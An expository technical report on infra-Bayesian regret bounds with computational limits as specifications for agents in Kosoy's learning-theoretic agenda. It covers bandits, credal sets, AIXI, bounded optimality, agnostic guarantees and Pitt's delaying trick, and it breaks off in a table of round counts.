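# Regret bounds with computational limits as specifications for infra-Bayesian agents

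## Agents, hypotheses, regret and refinement

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, developed it. Gelb (2025) writes in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that one of the agenda's broad aims is to prove mathematical statements about how an AI will behave over time in an environment it does not know.

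Such statements need a definition of good behaviour. The agenda's candidate is a performance guarantee with three parts: a class of hypotheses about the world, an upper limit on how far the agent may fall short under each of them, and a requirement that the agent's program finish its calculations in a feasible time. Learning theorists call the shortfall regret, so this report calls the guarantee a regret criterion. Its hypotheses come from infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of the agenda and lets a hypothesis leave parts of the world undescribed. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm that meets a guarantee of this kind for one class of hypotheses, and shows that several closely related classes are computationally intractable.

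### Policies, environments and AIXI

In learning theory, an agent acts over a sequence of rounds. In each round it picks an action, receives an observation and collects a reward, a number that measures how well the round went. The number of rounds is the horizon, written T, and the record of all actions and observations so far is the history. An environment is a rule that maps the history and the latest action to a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action, possibly at random.

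Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses the running example of a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird does not know. Always stepping on lever 3 is a policy, though probably a poor one. Another policy is to toss a coin for the first step, then on each later step choose the lever with the best record with probability 2/3 and a random lever otherwise. If the bird settles too early on the lever that looks best, it may never find a better one.

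The best-known account of an ideal policy is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In the definition that Leike and Hutter (2015) use in *On the Computability of AIXI*, the agent considers roughly all the environments that a computer program can describe, gives each a positive weight that favours simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the weighted mixture. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still put universal AI of this type at the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence. But no program can carry out the calculation, and Hutter called this the model's major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). Leike and Hutter also proved that no program is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's choice, even if it can keep revising its answer. Such a program does exist for a version that tolerates a small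 loss of reward, but nobody running it would know when it had run long enough. AIXI may also never come to act optimally if its weights are badly chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes one such case, a "dogmatic" prior under which the agent strongly believes that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward for ever. A regret bound is a weaker requirement than this ideal, and a program can meet it.

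### Regret when the environment belongs to a known class

The simplest setting for regret is the stochastic bandit, named after slot machines. The same actions are available in every round, and each has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know. Write E* for the expected reward per round of the best action. Then

regret = T·E* − (expected total reward the agent earned).

Regret compares an agent's reward with that of an imaginary agent who knew the environment from the start. Kosoy (2024), in the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews a standard algorithm called UCB ("upper confidence bound"). UCB adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. The agent is already doing well if this optimistic estimate is accurate. If it is too high, the agent learns this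 from the rewards, so it cannot make the mistake very often. With k actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret of UCB is at most 8√(kT ln T) + 3k over T rounds. For two actions, this bound is about 3,440 over ten thousand rounds, or 0.34 per round, and about 42,100 over a million rounds, or 0.04 per round. Total regret may therefore keep growing while regret per round shrinks towards zero. No policy can guarantee much better, because every policy has regret of at least a tenth of √(kT) on some bandit.

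These figures hold only if the true environment is in the class. Learning theorists call this case realizable, and they call the case where the true environment is outside the class nonrealizable. Gelb illustrates the difference with an agent that watches coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin does have a fixed bias, the prediction converges to it. If the sequence is instead one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the agent predicts heads with probability 6/9 after the first seven flips, just before the eight tails. At the end of every later run, the agent again favors the side that has just come up, and it stays wrong for longer each time.

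A policy can have low regret on a class of environments and still behave foolishly outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of a policy that takes the worse of two actions for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and the better one ever after. In any bandit the alternation soon breaks (fair coin flips reproduce a given pattern of twenty with a chance of about one in a million), so the policy has very low regret on the entire class. In an environment that always alternates, it takes the worse action forever. The example is contrived, by the essay's own description, but it is enough to show that a guarantee for one class does not automatically extend to nearby environments.

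The real world is nonrealizable for any agent in it, because it contains the agent itself and other agents who may be just as complex and may be trying to predict that agent. No agent can hold an exact model of all that. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes a sequence of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a regular pattern that is among the agent's hypotheses, while the odd-numbered bits fit none of them. A Bayesian agent, which spreads probability over complete descriptions and updates it on the evidence, can fail to learn even the regular half. It has no way to believe something about the even bits while leaving the odd ones open.

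### Credal sets and the adversary

A credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. It expresses the belief that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, with no view about where. Closed and convex mean that the set includes its limit points and every mixture of its members. The decision rule chooses the action whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. Requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't affect this choice, because adding limit points and mixtures never changes the lowest expected reward.

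Kosoy motivates the rule with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. People offered $100 for drawing a named colour usually value the bet less when the draw is from the second urn, whichever colour is named. No single probability of red explains this. If that probability is p, the two bets on the second urn are worth $100p and $100(1 − p), which add up to $100, so they can't both be worth less than the $50 that each bet on the first urn is worth. But if the probability of red can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 under the worst-case rule, while each bet on the first is still worth $50.

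In infra-Bayesian learning, a hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to each action or, in more general settings, to each policy. An ordinary environment is the special case in which every set has one member. Repeatedly choosing among actions with such sets is a robust bandit problem (an "imprecise bandit" in Kosoy's thesis), which Kosoy and Pathak set up as a game. One hypothesis in the class is true, but the agent does not know which. In each round, the agent picks an action x, and an adversary, called Murphy in infra-Bayesian writing, picks any distribution P that the true hypothesis allows for x. The agent then sees an outcome y drawn from P and receives the reward r(x, y). Murphy may respond to everything that has happened so far, as Appel and Kosoy stress in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Murphy need not be an actual enemy, and Kosoy treats it as a mathematical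 device for caution about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

Three formulas fix the rest:

v(x) = the minimum, over the distributions P allowed for x, of the expected reward of x

V = the maximum of v(x) over all actions x

R_T = T·V − (expected total reward over the T rounds)

Here v(x) is what action x guarantees, V is the value of the hypothesis, and R_T is the regret, with V taken from the true hypothesis. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best action for the actual world, whereas R_T compares it with the best guarantee available to someone who knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This standard is weaker, but it only requires the hypothesis class to contain a correct partial description of the world rather than a complete one.

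### An example with two actions

Suppose action A succeeds with a probability somewhere in [0.4, 0.9] and action B with probability exactly 0.5, and a success is worth 1. Then v(A) = 0.4 and v(B) = 0.5, so V = 0.5 and the rule chooses B. The two constant policies have the following results over 1,000 rounds.

| Policy | A succeeds 40% of the time | A succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 500 successes, regret 0 | 500 successes, regret 0 |
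| Always A | 400 successes, regret 100 | 900 successes, regret −400 |

The troubling case is in the top right cell, where an agent that always plays B has zero regret in the new sense even though A would have succeeded nine times in ten. By the ordinary measure, it has lost 400 successes. Regret in the new sense can also be negative, because the adversary may allow better outcomes than the hypothesis guarantees.

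Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, programmed an agent that behaves this way. Its two actions produced a reward with probabilities in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. The agent always took the second, which guaranteed an average reward of 0.4, and would have kept doing so however often the first had produced a reward. They defend this as correct because whatever sets the rewards might make the first action look attractive and then reduce its reward once the agent switches.

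Such caution can lower or raise regret, depending on the world. In another of their experiments, the action with the higher reward carried a chance of losing 1,000 in "risky" worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent left open whether its world was risky, and the researchers measured ordinary regret. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent assumed 1%, the Bayesian agent's median regret was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 1% were risky and the Bayesian agent assumed the correct figure, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

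So far the agent has had nothing to learn, because it knew the hypothesis. That changes with a second hypothesis, under which A's probability lies in [0.6, 0.9] and B's is still 0.5. Its value is 0.6, and if it is true, always playing B gives a regret of 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that must keep regret low under both hypotheses, without being told which is true, has to try A and be ready to go back to B if A's results get worse. An algorithm that keeps regret low under every hypothesis in a class is a learner for that class. The second hypothesis is also a refinement of the first, meaning that it allows only distributions that the first also allows. Refining a hypothesis can raise its value but never lower it.

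### Traps and running time

The agent can try A for a while without lasting harm because a poor round does not affect later rounds. In other settings, a single mistake may be permanent. Consider two environments. In the first, going left in the opening round leads to a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and going right leads to 0 forever; in the second, the directions are reversed. A policy that goes left with probability p has regret (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. The agent cannot avoid this by learning first, since the first informative observation comes after the opening choice. A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can still obtain. Robust bandits contain no traps because every round offers the same actions with the same credal sets.

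Even where learning is possible in principle, it may take too much computation. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input, n. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Many of those problems have resisted efficient solution, so researchers take NP-hardness as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. For robust bandits, the difficulty can arise even in planning, which means finding a near-optimal action when the true hypothesis is known. Planning in the example above only requires comparing 0.4 with 0.5, but Kosoy and Pathak show that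 it can be NP-hard when the actions are the points of a many-sided solid in many dimensions.

### Program refinement

Refinement, the last concept, comes from software engineering. A specification describes which behaviours of a program are acceptable, and a program refines the specification if everything it does is acceptable. For example, a routine that sorts people by age might have the specification "return the items in order". If Jones is 25 and Smith and Lee are both 30, Jones must come first, but Smith and Lee can follow in either order. Two routines that always order Smith and Lee differently can therefore both refine the specification. Read literally, the specification also allows a routine that returns an empty list, because an empty list counts as ordered. To rule this out, the specification must require the output to contain the same items as the input. Engineers often refine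 a specification in stages. They might first add that people of equal age stay in their original order, then write the code.

A regret bound can serve as the specification. In the two-action example, suppose the specification permits a regret of at most 50 over 1,000 rounds under the first hypothesis. The program that always plays B refines this specification. So does any program that plays A at most 500 times, because each play of A adds at most 0.1 to expected regret. The program that always plays A does not refine it, because the hypothesis allows a world in which that program's regret is 100. This is true even if A succeeds 90% of the time in the actual world.

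## Why specify an agent by a regret bound

A specification is useful if some program can meet it and every program that meets it behaves well. Kosoy argues that AIXI meets neither condition. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda dates from 2018. Its 2023 restatement, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from AIXI and treats solving the agenda's main problems as a way to repair AIXI.

### The cost of computing the ideal

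AIXI is impossible to run because even a single hypothesis can require too much computation. Some of the programs in its prior take astronomically long, others never stop, and no procedure can tell in general which these are. The vast number of hypotheses would not by itself make AIXI impossible to run. In a 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy compares AIXI with learning in a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in one of n states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The space of such processes is exponentially large in n, yet efficient algorithms learn to act well in whichever one is true because they exploit the problem's structure.

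Favouring programs that run quickly, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" does, typically makes the agent computable but still intractable. The crudest version would run every 100-bit program for a limited time and compare its predictions with the observations, and there are about 10³⁰ such programs. Kosoy therefore distinguishes two levels of feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, and strongly feasible if it runs in polynomial time over the full class even when the class is far too large to list.

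Strongly feasible learners exist for some narrow classes, such as Markov decision processes with few states. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, these classes exclude traps, usually have no built-in preference for simple hypotheses, and are too limited to describe the real world. The last problem arises because the number of possible states multiplies with each added object, so a world of only 20 objects, each with ten possible conditions, has 10²⁰ states.

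### One world rather than an average

Even if somebody could run AIXI, it could do very badly in a particular world, because it maximizes expected reward averaged over its prior. For example, suppose an agent plays 1,000 rounds. Action A always earns 0.5, while action B earns 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, and the prior gives world 2 a probability of 1 in 10,000. The best policy on average is never to try B, since one try would almost certainly lose half a point for a 1-in-10,000 chance of gaining 500. In world 2, this policy has a regret of 500. A policy that tries B first and then keeps whichever action is better has a regret of at most 0.5 in either world, though it does slightly worse on average.

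Kosoy objects that we only see one universe, so it's unclear why an agent that does well on average should do well in ours. Statistical learning theory usually sets a stricter standard, requiring the algorithm to approach optimal behaviour under every hypothesis in the class. Kosoy calls this a frequentist guarantee, and a regret bound is the most common kind in reinforcement learning.

Such a guarantee also gives a definition of learning. Kosoy says an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. A regret bound shows which facts an agent can learn, and how quickly. This matters for alignment because an AI meant to learn what people value needs enough information to do so within a practical time.

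Kosoy also appeals to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to gather berries and run away from lions, yet humans can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that some guarantee holds across very different environments. I would not put much weight on this argument.

Evolution may have selected, from many priors, one that suits this world. Good average performance under that prior would then explain human success just as well. But we would still need to explain why one simple prior suits both foraging for berries and building rockets.

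Defenders of AIXI can answer part of the complaint because, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, extra exploration eases the problem of bad priors. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one. But the improved agent is no easier to compute, and a result about its eventual behaviour doesn't show how fast it learns.

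Traps rule out any useful regret bound over all computable environments, and some environments without traps are simple to describe but slow to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of a terminal that rewards the agent only for typing the right password and lets it try again after every mistake. A 20-bit password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the environment, but an agent that doesn't know it needs about half a million attempts on average, whereas one that does can enter it in 20 steps. No learner can therefore have a regret bound that grows only polynomially with description length and the time needed to get from one state to another. Kosoy's tentative answer is to treat the password as irreducibly random and judge the agent only on the structured part of what it doesn't know.

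### From feasible computation to partial hypotheses

To do well under a hypothesis, an efficient agent must find a near-optimal policy for it in feasible time. Such a hypothesis is usually also feasible to simulate, since planning tends to be harder than simulation. But an agent can't simulate a world that contains the agent itself, so a hypothesis class simple enough for an efficient learner will not contain the true environment.

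This is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem. The difficulty of learning depends on the complexity of the whole class, and in principle a class could contain two hypotheses that are infeasible to compute but that one easy observation would tell apart. Kosoy accepts this but considers such cases contrived. To avoid the conclusion, someone would have to write down a feasibly learnable class that contains an exact description of the universe, without already knowing most of what the agent is supposed to find out.

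A partial description avoids the problem because it can be simple and true. Consider a commuter who believes that, whatever else happens, the 8:15 train arrives by nine with probability at least 95%. This belief leaves out the driver, the signals and the weather. It takes almost no computation to use, and it may be exactly right. Credal sets express beliefs of this kind, so an agent that uses them as hypotheses can have a true hypothesis in its class even though the world is far more complex than the agent.

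### Two agents that model each other

The argument is strongest when the environment contains another learner. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly show each other one side of a coin. Alice wins a point from Bob if the sides match, and Bob wins a point from Alice if they differ. Each assumes that the other shows the same side every round. A good strategy against such an opponent is to watch the first round and then choose the side that wins. But this strategy can switch sides after the first round, so it is not in the class of strategies that either player expects from the other. If both open with heads, Alice stays with heads, Bob switches to tails, and Alice loses every later round.

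Adding the new strategies to the class does not solve the problem, because the best response to the larger class may again lie outside it. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named this the grain of truth problem. A player's beliefs have a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to what the other player actually does. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who believe their opponents come from that class. Direct simulation fails because Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on forever.

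Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including programs that query the same oracle. The oracle's answers are consistent with what those programs then do. The class of environments computable with this oracle includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extended the result by proving that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. For unknown games, they proved a similar result for players who use Thompson sampling.

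Wyeth and colleagues regard the problem as solved, whereas Kosoy and Pathak still count it as open. It is open for a feasible agent, because the strategies are only "limit-computable": a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it is. Kosoy also objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the agents must use the same one, as if somebody had coordinated their designs in advance.

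Credal sets let Alice do without a full model of Bob. One of her hypotheses might be that Bob can do anything. This hypothesis is true of every Bob, and its value is 0. Alice can guarantee that value by tossing a fair coin that Bob can't see. Another hypothesis might be that Bob shows heads with probability at least 0.7 in every round. If that is true, Alice can guarantee 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round by showing heads, however complicated Bob's reasons are. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that two infra-Bayesian agents with access to randomness will converge to a Nash equilibrium in games like this one, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if their hypothesis classes contain the right hypotheses. For other games, the article offers research directions but no comparable result.

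### The frugal universal prior

If AIXI's prior is too expensive and the tractable ones are too poor, the agenda needs something in between. Kosoy calls it a frugal universal prior and asks for four properties:

1. It gives more weight to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. A near-optimal policy for each hypothesis is feasible to find. Kosoy suggests reading "feasible" as polynomial time in the length of the history and the length of the hypothesis's description.
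4. If there are no traps, a feasible learning algorithm has a good regret bound. Here the suggested reading is polynomial time in the length of the history.

Kosoy thinks the fourth property is probably strictly stronger than the third, since an agent may be able to plan under each hypothesis but unable to find out efficiently which one is true. The hypotheses may also be credal sets instead of complete environments.

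If time is measured against the length of the description, an algorithm that visits all 10²⁰ states of the 20 objects would fail, because their description might take a few lines. The planner has to exploit the world's structure, and much of the research is a search for languages that make this possible. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large models out of parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. Its optimal policies can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description, but in 2023 regret bounds for it were still future work.

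Kosoy hopes that feasible algorithms will eventually be proved, or at least conjectured, to satisfy infra-Bayesian regret bounds for a sufficiently rich class. Complexity theory already excludes some large classes, such as all short programs with a fixed polynomial time limit. Kosoy still suspects that a suitable class exists, because this would most simply explain the success of deep learning, in which fairly simple algorithms solve a wide range of problems. That is indirect evidence at best, since it doesn't identify the class. The 2023 article also listed the computational complexity of robust bandits as a question for further research, and Kosoy and Pathak have since found an efficient learner for one class of these bandits.

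### The best program for a given machine

A regret bound is not the only way to specify an agent with limited resources. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed to choose the best program that a given machine can run. Write V(l, M, E) for the utility that program l achieves on machine M in environment E, and p(E) for the probability of that environment. A program is bounded-optimal if it maximizes

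Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

over all the programs that M can run. The specification is feasible by definition, because the maximum is over actual programs.

Their chess example shows how this differs from perfect rationality. A program that searches every line of play to the end would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of about 67 million programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules.

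Russell and Subramanian also found bounded-optimal programs for simple cases. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has three rules for reading an address, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The next letter arrives at a random moment in the first ten seconds, and the machine then acts on the best rule it has completed. Running the rules from fastest to slowest has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the best rule has an expected value of 0.21, because the next letter often arrives before that rule finishes.

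Bounded optimality accounts for computation more precisely than a polynomial time limit does, since it counts every second on a particular machine. But it is still defined by average performance over a distribution of environments, so Kosoy's complaint about the one actual world applies to it too. It is also hard to use as a specification for a complex agent, because one must show that no other program on the machine does better, whereas many programs can meet a regret bound. Russell and Subramanian themselves relaxed the requirement with asymptotic bounded optimality, which generalizes the kind of optimality used in complexity theory.

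### Competing with a fixed set of policies

The usual response to nonrealizability is an agnostic guarantee. It makes no assumption about the environment and requires the agent to do almost as well as the best policy in some fixed set:

agnostic regret = (total reward of the best policy in the set) − (total reward of the agent)

With only a few actions, this is a better guarantee than the infra-Bayesian one. In the earlier example where A succeeded 90% of the time, an agent with 500 successes had no regret in the robust sense. An agent that competes with the two constant policies must get close to 900. It also has low regret in the robust sense, because it nearly matches the best action, and the action with the best guarantee earns at least V per round on average.

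Low regret is hard to guarantee when the set of policies is large. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in bandits with no assumptions about rewards, regret grows as the square root of the number of policies. Ignoring constants, an agent that competes with a million policies needs about 100 million rounds to bring its regret per round down to 0.1. There are impossibility results for infinite sets. Even in supervised learning, where the agent only has to label examples, many agnostic problems are computationally intractable although their realizable versions are easy. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic problem usually requires too much data, however much computing power the agent has.

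Kosoy gives an example in which a partial hypothesis helps. The actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and each has a fixed reward. If the reward is a quadratic function of the action, three trials determine it, and the agent can then calculate the best action. If the reward can be any function, trials reveal nothing about untried actions, and no agent can be sure of approaching the best one. The partial hypothesis is only that some quadratic function is a lower bound on the reward. The agent can take the most optimistic lower bound that fits its trials so far, play the action where that bound is highest, and repeat. It aims for the highest reward that any correct lower bound guarantees. Kosoy expected this method to converge quickly but did not derive a rate.

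The two approaches overlap, because a regret criterion can also express some agnostic guarantees. Some agnostic bounds in reinforcement learning allow a fixed loss per round, proportional to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. If that loss is 0.02, it adds 20,000 to regret over a million rounds, and more learning will not remove it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows how to rewrite bounds of this form in infra-Bayesian terms, using a generalization of credal sets that penalizes environments by their distance from the hypothesis.

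### From theory to implementation

Kosoy compares the role of proof in alignment to its role in cryptography, where a provably secure protocol won't protect somebody who uses their birthday as a password. Similarly, a proof that a design is aligned within a mathematical model reduces the question of whether the design is safe to whether the model's assumptions hold, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

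The plan in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is to develop a theory of agents and then use it to develop a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI works out what its user values and pursues it more effectively than the user could. In 2023 the protocol was still an informal sketch. Researchers would turn it first into a rigorous but unrealistic toy model, and then into a model that someone could conceivably implement under ideal conditions. The limits on computation would tighten along the way. An early toy model might require only that the agent be computable, or not even that, while a later one would require the agent to run in time polynomial in the length of a hypothesis's description. Other sciences would supply the facts about people and the physical world that the guarantees depend on.

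Verification comes at the last stage, when engineers build the system, and the plan leaves open how much they will do. At one extreme, they would implement an algorithm with a proven guarantee and formally verify that the production code satisfies it. At the other, they would build something only loosely based on the theory and argue that the differences don't matter. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy gives deep Q-learning as a precedent for the looser approach. Deep Q-learning trains neural networks by analogy with Q-learning, a simpler algorithm with a mathematical theory.

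Verified code would refine the regret bound in the strict sense, so the bound would hold wherever its assumptions do. If the agent's program is only analogous to the one in the theorem, the safety case depends on an informal argument that the two programs are alike in the ways that matter.

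## What the criterion requires, clause by clause

Nobody can check a program against a regret bound until somebody has written the bound down exactly. Kosoy and Pathak do this for robust bandits. They consider a family of problems, each with its own list of parameters φ that describes the actions, the outcomes, the reward function and the hypothesis class. Write |φ| for the length of that list in symbols. A learner is computationally efficient in their sense if it meets two conditions, for some polynomial P and some constant α above 0:

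1. Given φ and the history so far, it computes its next action in time polynomial in |φ| and T.
2. Its regret satisfies R_T ≤ P(|φ|) · T^(1−α), whichever hypothesis in the class is true.

In its exact form, the regret criterion requires one program, one P and one α to work for the whole family and for every horizon T. Total regret is at most P(|φ|)·T^(1−α), so average regret per round is at most P(|φ|)/T^α, which shrinks to zero as T grows. With α = 1/2, the bound grows as √T, and the learner that Kosoy and Pathak construct achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

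### Every hypothesis and every adversary

The learner does not receive the true hypothesis as input, and the length of that hypothesis's description appears in neither condition. In the class that Kosoy and Pathak study, a hypothesis consists of matrices whose entries can be any real numbers, so most hypotheses have no finite description, but the learner still has to do well under them.

The bound covers every hypothesis in the class, including every one that fits what the adversary does. In the earlier example, A's chance of success was at least 0.4 under one hypothesis and at least 0.6 under the other. Suppose the adversary keeps that chance at 0.7. Both hypotheses allow this, so the learner must have low regret against the higher of their two values, 0.6, and it can't settle for B. The definition puts no limit on the adversary's computing power.

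The time limit covers every possible history, so it applies even when the outcomes fit none of the hypotheses and the second condition guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Pathak rely on this in one of their hardness proofs, where they feed a learner outcomes that may contradict every hypothesis and count on it to finish anyway.

### Expected regret and bad runs

R_T is an average over possible runs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an expected regret of 1,000 over a million rounds might mean that the agent loses about 1,000 in every run, or that it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the full million.

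Kosoy and Pathak prove a stronger statement about their learner, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in a single run stays below an explicit limit that depends on δ only through a logarithm. The program never uses δ, so the same program satisfies the statement for every δ. To turn it into a bound on expected regret, they assume the worst possible loss in the remaining cases. With δ = 1/(T + 1)², which is about one in a trillion when T is a million rounds, those cases add at most the range of the reward divided by T. A high-probability bound therefore converts to an expected bound with little loss, while the reverse conversion gives a much weaker bound. A specification meant to rule out rare disasters should use the high-probability version.

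### The horizon

Both players know T from the start, and the learner uses it to decide how much to explore. A program that doesn't know T can get a similar guarantee by running the learner with a horizon of 1, then restarting it from scratch with horizons of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the game ends partway through the last of these stretches, the regret up to that point still can't exceed the bound for the full stretch, because an adversary could hold the remaining rounds to an average of V or less. With α = 1/2, the bounds for the stretches add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for a known horizon.

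### Which numbers are in unary

A time limit that is polynomial in the length of the input depends on how the input is encoded. The number 1,000 takes ten digits in binary but a thousand strokes in unary, the notation of tally marks. Kosoy and Pathak require unary for two parameters: an upper limit on the range of the reward and the inverse of a number S.

S describes the geometry of the hypotheses. Each hypothesis confines the average outcome to a flat slice through a ball, and when S is small, the slice can be nearly tangent to the ball. Such slices are hard to learn because a small error in their position changes them a great deal. In a disc of radius 1, a line that passes 0.99 from the centre cuts off a chord of length 0.28, and moving the line outward by 0.01 shrinks the chord to a point. Moving a line through the centre by the same amount only shortens its chord from 2 to 1.9999.

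The regret bound grows as (1 + 1/S)². If 1/S is 2ⁿ, it takes n + 1 digits to write in binary, but the bound contains a factor of about 4ⁿ, which is not polynomial in n. In unary, φ is at least 2ⁿ symbols long, and the same factor is roughly the square of that length. The learner therefore meets the criterion when unary is used, although its behaviour and regret are unchanged. Such a guarantee is useful only when the parameters are fairly short in unary.

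The criterion treats the horizon T in the same way, allowing the learner time polynomial in T rather than just in the number of T's digits. This is reasonable because the learner has to make T moves. Kosoy and Pathak count time in single-bit operations and assume that every observation is a rational number of polynomial length, because no program can read an infinite decimal.

### Simulating, planning and learning

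"Polynomial time" can describe simulating a hypothesis (generating outcomes it allows), planning for it, or learning the class. The criterion limits only the time for learning, but the three tasks are connected.

Planning can be far harder than simulation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees only clues to the current state of the world. A program can simulate such a process in polynomial time, but finding a near-optimal policy for it is PSPACE-hard, and therefore NP-hard. In degenerate cases, planning can be easy even though simulation is infeasible, because one lever is always the best.

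Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient learner also gives an efficient planner, provided that a program can simulate the adversary's worst replies. To plan for a known hypothesis, the planner runs the learner in a simulated game in which that hypothesis is true and the adversary always replies with nearly the worst distribution allowed. It then returns the action from a randomly chosen round. Low regret means that the learner's average action was nearly optimal, so a randomly chosen one probably is too. With P = 1,000 and α = 1/2, their proof uses 3.6 billion simulated rounds to find, with probability at least 2/3, an action within 0.1 of the best. This is slow but polynomial, so a class in which planning is NP-hard can't have an efficient learner unless randomized programs can solve every NP problem efficiently.

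Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a family of problems in which planning takes about n² steps, but an efficient learner would solve an NP-hard problem. The first observation contains all the information the learner needs, but extracting it takes too much computation.

### Pitt's delaying trick

A simpler criterion would require polynomial running time and sublinear regret, meaning average regret goes to zero as T grows. Kosoy and Pathak reject it because almost any slow learner can satisfy it by waiting.

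Suppose a learner for problems of size n calculates for 2ⁿ steps before its first move and then has a regret of √T. We can modify it to skip the calculation and play a default action in every round whenever T is less than 2ⁿ. The calculation then takes at most T steps, so the new program runs in polynomial time. For any fixed n its regret is sublinear, because it is √T for every horizon from 2ⁿ upward. But when n is 100, the program plays only the default action unless the horizon is at least about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rounds, which would take about 40 quadrillion years at a million rounds per second.

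The full criterion excludes this program. With P(n) = n³ and α = 1/2, it permits a regret of 10⁶ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁶ when n = 100 and T = 10²⁰, but the delayed learner may lose a point in every round, or 10²⁰ in total. A larger polynomial or a smaller α would not make the program qualify, because just below the threshold P(n) would have to be at least about 2 to the power αn, which grows faster than any polynomial.

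Both parts of the bound are needed to exclude the delayed learner. If the factor in front could be any function of n, the learner would qualify with a bound of 2^(n/2) · √T. If the factor had to be polynomial but the dependence on T only had to be sublinear, the learner would qualify with n · T/log₂ T, because log₂ T is less than n while it is stalling.

The trick comes from the theory of language learning. In a framework from 1967 called identification in the limit, a learner reads an endless stream of examples and must eventually settle on a correct description of the language behind them. A natural efficiency requirement is that each update take time polynomial in the size of the data so far. *Inductive Inference, DFAs, and Computational Complexity* (Pitt, 1989) showed that this requirement excludes nothing, because any successful learner can put off its expensive work until it has seen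 enough data. *Efficiency in the identification in the limit learning paradigm* (Eyraud, Heinz and Yoshinaka, 2016), a survey, described how best to build efficiency into the framework as still an open problem.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) describes a version in which the learner, instead of idling, works through a list of candidate programs and discards those that contradict the data. When it reaches its step limit, it returns the first candidate it has not yet discarded. The paper calls this a "cheap trick", and its drawback is that the learner's current answer may contradict data it has already seen.

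### How much the constants matter

The criterion still permits a delay of polynomial length, which can be very long. It guarantees average regret of at most ε once T reaches (P/ε)^(1/α). The table gives this number of rounds for ε = 0.01.

| Factor P | α = 1/2 | α = 1/3 | α = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
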